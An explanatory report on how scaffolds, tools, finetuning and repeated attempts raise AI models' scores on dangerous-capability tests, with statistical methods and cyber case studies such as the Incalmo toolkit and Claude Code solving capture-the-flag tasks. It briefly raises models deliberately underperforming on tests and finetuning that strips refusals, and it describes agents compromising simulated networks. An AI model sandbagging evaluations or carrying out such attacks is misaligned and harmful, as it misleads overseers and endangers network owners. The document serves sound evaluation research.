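# How scaffolds, tools, retrieval and repeated attempts raise scores on dangerous-capability tests

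## What a tester can add to a bare model

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI system performs tasks relevant to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, planning work with pathogens or toxic chemicals, or carrying out long projects without human direction. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in response to input. The companies that build these models test them before release and often during development. Government institutes and independent organisations also run their own tests.

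Evaluators cannot safely stage the harm itself, so they test by proxy. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind such tests, describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a future system could cause harm, identify precursor skills that would appear before the dangerous ones, write tasks that stand in for those skills, and try to get the model to do them. If the model ever succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place. The procedure assumes that enough time and computing power separate the precursor from the full skill for somebody to notice and act, and a test that misses the precursor leaves less of both.

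Whether a skill is dangerous also depends on who would use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that explains a laboratory method may help a novice a great deal but be no help to a state programme whose staff already know the method.

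### What hangs on a score

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous skill at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before it deploys the model. A model reaches Critical when it poses a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Safeguards are then required during development as well, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would suffice.

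A test that understates a model's capability can end OpenAI's inquiry into it. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If the scores fall below those levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

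OpenAI has already made decisions of this kind. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the company treated all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and fitted safeguards to match. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The same month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

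Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ties tests to decisions more loosely. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) matches thresholds to mitigations in a table, but the company declines to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Test results are one kind of evidence in its periodic Risk Reports. Lawmakers have built on such company policies; GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. More laws may follow. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants government agencies or licensed third parties to conduct mandatory testing and regulators to have the power to block a release.

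Two of OpenAI's Critical definitions cover more than a model that only writes text. The cyber definition concerns a "tool-augmented model", and the biological one includes a model connected to laboratory tools and equipment. A tester who asks only for written answers has not tested the systems those definitions describe.

### One exercise, with and without the loop

Cyber testers often use capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the player has to recover a hidden string, the flag. The flag lets a program check success automatically. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) contains fifteen of these tasks. In one, which is quite harmless, the player has to download a large file over a slow connection and compute the flag, which is the file's hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from the file's contents.

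In bare prompting, the tester gives the model one attempt to answer in text, with no tools and no loop. The model may name the right commands and explain them correctly, but it cannot produce the flag, because it has never seen the file and cannot guess a hash. It scores zero however much it knows about file transfers.

Now put the same model inside a scaffold, the program around a model that feeds it context, runs the actions it chooses and returns the results. (Many authors call this a harness.) A model running inside a scaffold is an agent, and it works in a loop:

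1. The scaffold sends the model the task: the goal, the machine at its disposal and the format for writing commands.
2. The model replies with some reasoning and, set off by agreed marks, one command, here to start the download. So far it has only written text.
3. The scaffold picks the command out of the reply and runs it on an isolated machine, a sandbox.
4. Whatever the machine prints goes back to the model as the next message. Suppose it reports that the connection dropped halfway.
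5. The model reads this and chooses its next action, perhaps to resume the transfer. Choice, execution and result repeat until the file is complete and the model has computed the hash.
6. The model submits the string and the scaffold checks it. If the agent reaches the maximum number of turns first, the attempt fails.

The model is the same in both cases, but the loop gives it access to the file and a chance to recover from a dropped connection. Small details of the scaffold also matter. 3CB gives the agent a simulated terminal that lets it page through long output and interrupt a program that hangs. A cruder scaffold that accepted only single commands might leave the agent stuck. A correct decision also has no effect if the scaffold fails to recognise the command because of a stray character.

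Official testers work the same way. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, ten attempts each. The team used ReAct, a common loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

### The additions and the limits they remove

The easiest addition is a better prompt. A tester can tell the model to plan before it acts, or give it facts it can't know, such as today's date or how the scaffold works. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests how well models act on their own, says testers should also provide at least room to reason step by step, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way to handle tasks too long for the model's context. The context is the text a model can take in at one time, and its maximum length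 is fixed.

**Code execution** lets the model run a program, use any error messages to fix it, and run it again. Without this tool, the model has to write the program correctly the first time and do any arithmetic unaided. The benefit depends on how well the model uses the tool. METR has seen agents fail by writing a long block of code all at once instead of building and testing it piece by piece.

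**Search and retrieval** supply facts the model lacks by fetching text from the web or a document store and placing it in the model's context. A model's knowledge stops at some date and has gaps before then, especially in specialised subjects. Retrieval too can fail, for example when the browsing tool garbles a page or the model guesses instead of looking something up.

**Memory and context compaction** make long tasks possible. Commands and their results take up context, and a long attempt eventually fills it. A scaffold can cut old output, have the model write a summary and continue from that (compaction), or let it keep notes in files and reread them (memory). The hash exercise hardly needs any of this. A cyber range does need it, because it is a simulated network where an attack takes many dependent steps and something found early may matter hours later. Autonomy tests that report a time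 horizon also need it. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Compaction involves a trade-off, as METR observes, because the summary must be short enough to free up context but detailed enough to keep what the model needs.

**Helper agents** are other running copies of the model to which the main agent gives parts of the task. Each starts with a nearly empty context and returns only its findings. Testers can also have several copies criticise one another's answers. As with summaries, the risk is that a fact found by one copy may never reach the copy that needs it.

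**A larger budget** lets the agent work longer on a task. The token budget caps the number of tokens, or word pieces, that an agent may read and write in one attempt. METR's example test protocol (2024) gives each task its own token budget. An agent that checks every step may run out before it finishes, while another may submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. METR suggests that a scaffold can prevent the second problem if it shows the agent how much budget remains and prompts it to check its work. Testers therefore need to choose the budget and the scaffold together.

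**More attempts** reduce the role of luck, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Testers write pass@1 for the chance that one attempt succeeds and pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts does. When a program can check the answer, as with the flag in a capture-the-flag challenge, finding a successful attempt is trivial. Otherwise, a person or another program has to pick the best answer.

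### Elicitation and the gap it leaves

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, covers most of the additions above under that name. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score better elicitation would have produced. If a test recorded 20% and a better scaffold would have reached 35%, the gap was 15 percentage points. The tester knows only the recorded score until someone builds the better scaffold, which may never happen.

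METR gives three reasons not to test a model only as the company ships it. First, somebody may steal the model or obtain it openly and modify it. Second, even if that cannot happen, the many users of a widely available model will try a great many prompts and tools, and no tester can set a firm upper limit on what they will find. Third, the developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while it kept most of the underlying skill. Active elicitation makes it harder to hide that skill.

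Testers care more about the best a model can do than about its average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) defines the target as what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to work around incidental failures. If a CAPTCHA stops a model, the result reveals little about the model's skill at the task itself. METR calls such obstacles spurious failures, which also include software bugs, ethical refusals and instructions that the scaffold accidentally cut off. It wants testers to fix them or count the run as a success. METR says a real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, should count as a failure if genuine efforts to fix it on practice tasks have not worked. It places trade-offs, where a change that helps on one task may hurt on another, between these two categories. METR describes the categories as informed guesses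 from experience that it had not confirmed by experiment.

Testers can also overestimate a model. METR accepts in its notes on the method that this happens when they excuse real failures as spurious. A set-up that took a skilled team months to build may also be a poor guide to what a lone novice could do with the same model. AISI therefore uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical ability, subject knowledge and computing resources. OpenAI aims to measure the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, and uses the best scaffolds available at the time. That seems the right standard, but it requires testers to judge the adversary as well as the model, and two competent testers may disagree about what a criminal group can build.

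A score thus describes a model and its test set-up together. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that a claim about a model that omits how the tester elicited the result is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Tools around the model and training inside it

None of the additions described so far changes the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training that determine how it responds. A tester can remove the scaffold and have the bare model back. Finetuning, by contrast, changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, so the tester ends up with a different model.

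Finetuning a model is easy to confuse with adding tools or other aids around it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* sorts improvements made after the main training into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for finetuning. Only the last is training by definition, but tool use may also require finetuning, because Epoch AI defines it as teaching a system to use new tools. A developer pays for finetuning once, whereas extra attempts cost something every time.

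Access matters more than cost in judging what an attacker could do. Anyone who can send text to a model can build a scaffold for it, but finetuning requires the weights or a service through which the developer allows it. OpenAI therefore gives finetuning as an example of what its tests should include when it plans to release a model's weights. METR goes further and asks for at least basic finetuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing goals before the test begins. AISI's list of techniques includes no training, so two testers can mean different things when they both report that they elicited a model thoroughly.

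A model that refuses hazardous questions has usually learned to do so in training, and METR expects a small amount of finetuning to remove the refusals. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, which may be a separate variant from the one it releases. The resulting score fairly estimates what the model can do, but it does not describe the product that the public will use. It also can't be compared directly with a score from the public version in a better scaffold, because both the weights and the tools differ. To measure what the tools contributed, a tester has to run the same weights with and without them.

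## Setting up the comparison and measuring the gain

Comparing a model with and without an addition, such as a tool, measures the addition's effect only if nothing else changes between the two runs, including the model itself. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public ranking of AI agents on ordinary work such as coding and web browsing, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that some providers swap the weights behind a model's name without notice, and that resellers may serve differently compressed copies under one name. A tester who runs the bare model in March and the agent in June may therefore be comparing two models. It is safer to use one dated version, run both conditions close together and keep settings such as reasoning effort the same.

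A scaffold can also change the wording of the tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models in four set-ups on questions about traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. One scaffold, which splits a job into pieces and merges the answers, seemed to affect the scores. The researchers suspected that it had also converted the questions to another format, and they ran 4,400 further evaluations to check. The models' safety scores changed substantially from one format to another. A scaffold that turns a multiple-choice question into an open one therefore changes the test as well as the model's working conditions.

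*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on the same questions. Starace acknowledges that one scaffold had different tools, so any gap between it and the other two mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

Token use is harder to keep constant, because most additions change it. With bare prompting, the model stops after one answer, while an agent may read and write a hundred times as much text. A tester can give the bare model extra attempts until it has used as many tokens as the agent, which shows whether the tool helps more than repeated attempts do. Alternatively, the tester can let the agent use as many tokens as it needs and report the number beside the score.

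The gain from one addition also depends on the others. Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks with a small budget and no command line, 12% with a larger budget alone, 20% with a command line alone and 40% with both. The command line adds 10 points on the small budget and 28 on the large one, so no single number describes its effect. Testing every combination of ten additions would take 1,024 conditions, so in practice testers have to guess which pairs interact and test those.

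Under AISI's protocol, researchers are expected to choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis when they design the experiment, and to run a pilot study. They report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat failed work, but also because reporting only the successes would exaggerate what a typical addition achieves.

### Development tasks and test tasks

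Testers improve a scaffold by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. If they do this on the tasks that produce the final score, some of the improvement will be specific to those tasks. They therefore keep a development set for tuning and a separate test set for the final score. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an outline of how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills, describes several rounds of changes to prompts, scaffold and finetuning using the development set. The rounds stop when no spurious failures remain and further effort brings little improvement. The tester then freezes the scaffold and runs the model on the test set.

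Luck alone can produce a large false gain without this separation. For example, a tester might run twenty versions of a scaffold once each on the same 40 tasks and report the best score. If every version has a 30% chance of solving any task, the best score will average about 44%, and 14 points of that are chance. On fresh tasks, the winning version would average 30%.

Test tasks can also leak directly into a scaffold's prompt. Kapoor and colleagues evaluated agents for their leaderboard in a scaffold that came with a customer-service benchmark. An automated search of the logs then showed that the worked examples in the scaffold's prompt included actual tasks from the benchmark. They discarded the results, although they had already paid for the runs. Leakage also occurs when tasks that differ only in surface detail are divided between the development and test sets, so it is best to keep each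 family of tasks in one set.

The baseline needs tuning as well. If a team spends two months on the scaffold and five minutes on the bare model's prompt, part of the difference in scores comes from the unequal effort.

### Repeated runs and intervals

Because a model's answers vary, one run per task gives a noisy score. Repeated runs reduce that noise, but they do not make up for a small number of tasks. Suppose an agent tries 20 tasks ten times each, and solves ten of them every time and the other ten never. The repeats add no information about how it would do on new tasks. A formula that treats all 200 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 7 points either side of the agent's 50% score. The correct calculation uses 20 results, one per task, and gives about 22 points either side.

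Resampling whole tasks, a form of the method that statisticians call the bootstrap, avoids this error:

1. Keep all the attempts at a task together, under both conditions.
2. From a test of, say, 50 tasks, draw 50 at random, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the score with and without the addition on that same draw, and note the difference.
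4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Using the same draw for both conditions cancels out much of the difficulty they share, since a hard task tends to be hard with or without the addition. Starace ran three attempts per question and used the same 5,000 draws for every scaffold.

That experiment also shows why testers should decide early how to count runs that crash. A software fault affected two of the scaffolds more than the third. When Starace dropped the affected runs instead of counting them as failures, the gap between one model's best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions grew from 14 to 28 points.

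Differences that look clear in a table of averages are often statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared scaffolds for programming work and calculated confidence intervals for the differences by resampling paired tasks. Only the interval for the largest difference excluded zero.

### Points, ratios, odds and cost

The gain between two scores can be expressed in several ways, which can give very different results. An addition that raises a score from 5% to 30% and another that raises a score from 60% to 85% both add 25 percentage points, but the first multiplies the score by 6 and the second by about 1.4.

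| Score without and with the addition | Percentage points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 30% | 25 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 60% to 85% | 25 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

A gain in **percentage points** is the score with the addition minus the score without it. It is easy to check against a pass mark, but the two gains are equal by this measure, even though the first turns a model that almost never succeeds into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. The possible gain is also limited by the starting score, so a model that already scores 85% can gain at most 15 points, however good the addition.

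The ratio of the new score to the old makes the same gain in percentage points look larger when the starting score is low. Comparing failure rates has the opposite effect. Going from 60% to 85% cuts failures from 40% to 15%, a factor of 2.7, while going from 5% to 30% cuts them from 95% to 70%, a factor of only 1.4.

**The odds ratio** divides the odds of success with an addition by the odds without it, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rise from 5% to 30% takes the odds from 0.053 to 0.43, a ratio of 8.1. The chance of success is only six times as high, though people often misread the odds ratio as "eight times as likely to succeed". Averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty distorts the ratio. If an addition raises easy tasks from 50% to 90% and hard ones from 10% to 50%, it multiplies the odds by 9 on each. If there are equally many easy and hard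 tasks, the overall score rises from 30% to 70%, an odds ratio of only 5.4.

**Cost at equal accuracy** compares how much money two set-ups need to reach the same score. It suits questions about attackers with limited money, but it depends on prices. By the time Kapoor and colleagues wrote, the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices on three of eight benchmarks when judged by token use, but on only one when judged by dollar cost. An attacker who runs stolen weights pays for hardware instead of the developer's price per token, so dollar figures are an even weaker guide in that case.

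Cost comparisons should also use the same model with each scaffold. On a web-browsing benchmark, one scaffold cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, and their scores were two points apart. The cheaper run used GPT-5 and the more expensive one used Claude Sonnet 4, so the ninefold difference in cost cannot be attributed to the scaffolds alone.

### A baseline of zero

Bare prompting often scores zero on tasks that require action, as in the file-hash exercise. Suppose the bare model solves none of 50 tasks and the agent solves ten. The gain is 20 percentage points, but calculating a ratio of the scores or an odds ratio would require dividing by zero. If the bare model had solved one task by luck, the ratio of the scores would have been 10, and if it had solved two, the ratio would have been 5.

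Analysts sometimes add a small constant to every count to avoid dividing by zero. Adding half a success and half a failure on each side gives an odds ratio of 26, while adding a tenth of each gives 126, so the result depends heavily on the constant chosen. Resampling also fails, because every sample drawn from fifty failures contains only failures, and the interval for the success rate runs from zero to zero. But a model with a true success rate of almost 6% would fail all fifty tasks about one time in twenty.

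The sound approach is to report the raw counts and the difference in points. To compare the sizes of gains, a tester can choose a simple baseline scaffold that sometimes succeeds, or add easier tasks.

### Converting a gain into training compute

None of these measures allows a fair comparison between, say, a gain in mathematics and a gain in web research. Tom Davidson and three co-authors tried to solve this in the 2023 study from Epoch AI that sorted improvements into five kinds. Their common unit is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The compute-equivalent gain of an addition follows from four steps:

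1. Measure the score of a model that its developer trained as efficiently as possible with compute C, without the addition.
2. Measure the same model's score with the addition.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach this higher score without the addition.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the addition helped as much as five times the training compute would have. The team searched published results for a small model that, with an addition, beat a larger model without it. The gain is then at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the small model's. The team ran no experiments.

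LATS is a scaffold that explores many possible solutions as branches of a tree. On a programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 prompted with a few worked examples. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the estimated gain was more than 10, at about 80 times the running cost. Toolformer is a small model finetuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its estimated gain exceeded 20 on some mathematics and factual questions but was 1, meaning no gain, on translation, even though it had access to a translation system.

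Epoch AI put the typical gain of the methods it surveyed at 5 to 30 times, and AISI still cited a range of 5 to 20 times in its 2025 protocol. These figures are now dated, because the underlying results come from GPT-4 and earlier models.

The conversion also has weaknesses that newer data would not fix. It measures the gain against the benefit of more training, so a huge value can mean only that more training does little for that benchmark. The gain can also vary with model size. Few developers train a whole family of models with ideal efficiency, and Epoch AI acknowledges that one undertrained Google model inflated its estimate for step-by-step reasoning. Two of its 13 estimates, including the one for Toolformer, compare models from different families. Researchers also tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method does well.

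The zero baseline is again the worst problem for dangerous-capability tests. If no bare model can do a task, however much compute goes into training it, C′ does not exist. Epoch AI therefore gives no estimate for many agent scaffolds and suggests comparing one scaffold with another. Eli and Joel, who extended the study for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, concluded that the data were too limited to forecast how gains grow over time. They recommended measuring performance directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities, which is the better approach where such benchmarks exist.

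### Scaffolds and models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds using the leaderboard's data on 18 models. Most benchmarks had results from both a specialist scaffold, built for that benchmark, and the leaderboard's own generalist scaffold, in which the model acts only by writing Python code. They measured accuracy in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success, reasoning that a rise from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in skill than a one-point rise in the middle of the scale.

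In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The team estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the cost of a fixed level of performance about tenfold a year, so the change of scaffold was equivalent to roughly two years of progress. However, the hundredfold figure comes from curves of the best results available at each price in each scaffold. Those results can come from different models, so the figure may not describe one model in two scaffolds.

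The researchers also examined how much of the variation in scores comes from scaffolds and how much from models. A regression on price and benchmark alone explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reach a more cautious result using an expanded set of data from the same leaderboard. Their statistical model gives about a one-in-two chance that models account for more of the lasting variation than scaffolds do. The analyses use different methods, and only Gundlach's controls for price, so they do not flatly contradict each other. The split between models and scaffolds also depends on which models are in the sample. Eighteen leading models differ less from one another than a group that includes weak models, and this alone increases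 the scaffolds' share of the variation. This evidence is therefore too weak to support the claim that scaffolds matter more than models.

The evidence is firmer that a scaffold can help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and reasoning, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist research scaffold raised some models' accuracy and lowered others'. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order, close to the 50% expected by chance. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, the specialist scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues had earlier found the specialist ahead in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. A gain measured on one model is therefore poor evidence of the gain on another.

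Adding tasks does not remove this dependence on the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues measure how reliably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = M ÷ (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. MT is the variance due to particular models suiting particular tasks, MS is the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining noise. The numbers of tasks and scaffolds are t and s. As t grows, MT/t and R/(t × s) shrink towards zero, but MS/s does not change. With the scaffolds on the leaderboard, even unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. On the web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

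Gundlach and colleagues describe their study as a first pass, and it has considerable limits. They measure nearly every gain against one generalist scaffold that already has tools, and many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. The specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks and do worse on other work. Each scaffold combines several features, so the data cannot be used to separate the effect of memory, for example, from that of search. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the researchers' guidance, and Claude models were among those compared. The leaderboard has some ordinary science tasks but none on cyber-attacks or on biological or chemical weapons, so its numbers cannot be applied to tests of those skills.

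To find the most a model can do, the team advises running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. Testers should use development tasks to choose the best scaffold, because choosing it by its test score would count luck as a gain, as in the example of the twenty identical scaffolds.

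## Choosing scaffolds and tools for cyber tests

Scaffolds for cyber tests differ mainly in how much of an attack the model has to carry out itself. With a plain command line, the model writes every command. With a specialised toolkit, it specifies a whole attack step, such as gaining access to another machine, and the toolkit performs it. General-purpose agents with security tools fall between the two. The choice of scaffold can change a result from zero to complete success, and it also determines which kind of attacker the result applies to.

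### Three set-ups and the attackers they represent

In the plain command-line set-up, testers usually give the model a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common security programs. The model has to choose the right program, write the command correctly, interpret the output and keep track of what it has found. Anyone can download the same programs, so a success is good evidence of the model's own skill. This set-up represents somebody who has access to the model and an ordinary machine but no special software. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that chooses the right step but gets one detail of the command wrong may score the same as one that could not identify the step.

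General agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both built for programming, come with a ready-made loop, and their users may need no expertise. In a study by RAND, an American research institute, people had up to eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones, even if they had a technical background. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. A person intervened only when a process hung.

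A plain agent can now represent a novice who can install a program. The study cannot show how much the agent's loop contributed, because the models were also newer. One model also used another model's earlier progress on the same target, which saved time and money. To compare models fairly, testers need to restore the target to its original state between runs.

Testing with a specialised toolkit simulates an attacker who has already written or bought software for the job, and much of the skill the test measures comes from whoever built the toolkit. This suggests a well-funded group, but once someone publishes the toolkit, novices can use it too.

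None of these set-ups includes a person working alongside the model, as some attackers do. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* discusses GTG-1002, a real operation in which people chose the targets and AI carried out much of the attack using various tools. People also routinely checked the model's output, which sometimes included invented vulnerabilities. A test of a model acting alone may underestimate what a skilled group could do with the same scaffold.

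### Ten simulated networks with and without Incalmo

Incalmo is a specialised toolkit built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One reproduced the layout, services and weaknesses of the network breached in 2017 at Equifax, an American credit bureau. Another drew on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company. The rest followed common company layouts or earlier research. The goal in nine networks was to copy out all the critical data, and in the pipeline network it was to reach the machines that control physical equipment.

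The researchers first ran three models without the toolkit, with five attempts per network. Each model had a Kali machine with all the necessary programs, a goal and the network's outside addresses. None completed an attack on any network. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, copying one file out of 25 in a single attempt. The team also tried PentestGPT, which suggests steps to a human operator. The operator entered its commands without adding ideas, and PentestGPT achieved no part of any goal. OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, is missing from the results because a safeguard stopped it from attacking.

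The team described each network as an attack graph to measure how far the failed attempts got. The points on the graph are states an attacker can reach, such as control of a particular server, and the arrows are actions that lead from one state to another. The Equifax graph has 246 states. Without the toolkit, the models' best attempts reached between 1% and 30% of the states, depending on the network. Models often chose commands that could not bring them closer to any state. When they chose a useful action, they often wrote the command incorrectly.

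Incalmo tackles both problems. An attack proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives a description of the toolkit, the goal and some initial facts about the network.
2. It writes a short program that requests one or more of five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, look for information on a machine, or copy data out.
3. Ordinary software, with no language model inside it, turns each request into commands and runs them.
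4. The toolkit returns a brief result and updates its record of the network.
5. The model can query that record, or ask another part of the toolkit which routes through the network look possible. It then chooses the next task, and the process repeats until the model declares that it has finished or 75 minutes have passed.

The researchers ran six models with Incalmo, again with five attempts per network: Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. At least one model achieved the full goal on five networks and part of it on four others. On the Equifax network, all six copied some of the data and four copied everything from its 48 databases. Across the ten networks, the best attempts reached 48% to 100% of the states in the attack graph.

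These figures describe the best attempt on each network rather than a typical one, because a network counted as compromised if any attempt by any model succeeded. The models made 30 attempts on each network with the Incalmo toolkit and 15 without it. The extra attempts are unlikely to explain the gap, since four models each reached more than 99% of the states in the Equifax network with Incalmo, and the same four reached only 0.8% without it.

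### How much of the success belonged to the toolkit

Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo to find out which ones mattered. In one version, they replaced the five large tasks with 19 small predefined actions. These actions mirrored the library that the large tasks use, and the models could still query the network record and the possible routes. No model achieved any part of any goal. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had obtained one file with a plain command line, but obtained none in this version. A difference of one file is weak evidence, but a fixed set of tools can clearly take options away from a model as well as help it.

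In another version, the models kept the large tasks but could not query the record or the routes, and some attacks still succeeded. Restoring the queries let models at least partly succeed on one to five more networks. Most of the gain therefore came from the software that carried out the steps.

In a later version of the paper, the researchers kept Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the planner and tested replacing the software for each of the five tasks with an agent that also ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Each agent had up to ten exchanges to complete its task. The system failed on all three networks when agents handled all five tasks. It could still succeed on all three when an agent handled only one, depending on which task it was. For example, the system obtained critical data or machines on every network when an agent handled only the movement between machines.

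A toolkit can greatly raise the score of a model that is already moderately good at every part of a task. For example, a model that performs each of five necessary steps correctly 80% of the time completes all five only about 33% of the time, if the steps are independent. If reliable software handles four of the steps, the figure rises to 80%.

This version of the paper also has a larger test, with 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. The team designed ten by hand and generated the layouts of the other 30 with a program. Incalmo failed on three networks, which required it to look for weaknesses from outside the network and then again from inside. The model did not seem to understand that the two views could differ. In some successful cases, the model obtained one critical asset and stopped, although it could have asked the toolkit for further routes. These were planning failures that more reliable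 execution would not have fixed.

The same version examines why the best alternative, a command-line scaffold with expert-written prompts, did so much worse. In the networks the team analysed in detail, 47% to 90% of its tasks were irrelevant to the attack, and it carried out 6% to 41% incorrectly. Unhelpful output also filled its context. One run of 108 commands left a context of 54,000 tokens, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command.

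The researchers ran Caldera, an established program that imitates attackers without using a language model. It did not solve the networks and often attacked its own machine. Caldera lacks Incalmo's large tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. Running Incalmo with a simple script that requests every available task in turn would better isolate the model's contribution. If the script compromised as many networks as the model did, the toolkit would account for almost all of the score.

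Scores also depend on how well the toolkit matches the test. The first version of Incalmo contained only five exploits, programs that take advantage of a known weakness. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2025 summary that the researchers had built some of the tools specifically for these scenarios, and that real networks would require new ones. The simulated networks also had no active defences. The five complete successes out of ten therefore apply to attackers who already have the right tools for the network.

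### A newer model with only standard tools

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax simulation. With a Kali machine and a plain command line, Sonnet 3.5 spent its time searching its own machine, decided the environment was too restricted and gave up without finding the target network. With Incalmo, the same model took data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in two of five trials. It recognised a well-known weakness, wrote its own code to exploit it and reached the databases through the first machine it had entered.

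Two successes in five trials give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 85%. The two models' successes may also have differed in scale. Anthropic lists data from at least two databases for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 48 for the older model with the toolkit. In the follow-up, Sonnet 4.5 could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine simulated networks without the toolkit.

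Even so, the toolkit contributed less on at least one network. Sonnet 3.5 had needed software to supply knowledge of the weakness and a way to exploit it, but Sonnet 4.5 supplied both itself. Anthropic interprets the earlier success with Incalmo as evidence that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to recover from difficulties. That seems plausible, though the toolkit also helped with planning by keeping a record of the network and listing possible routes. The weakness dated from 2017 and was extensively documented in public, so the result provides little evidence about whether Sonnet 4.5 could find an unknown one.

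When Sonnet 3.5 was current, a tester who gave models only a command line would have recorded a score close to zero. Testing with the toolkit would have given earlier warning of what a later model could do without it. This is a good reason to run both set-ups, and to repeat the command-line test whenever a new model appears. Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, and Sperisen and colleagues expect simulated networks without defenders to become too easy soon.

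### What two weeks of tuning achieved

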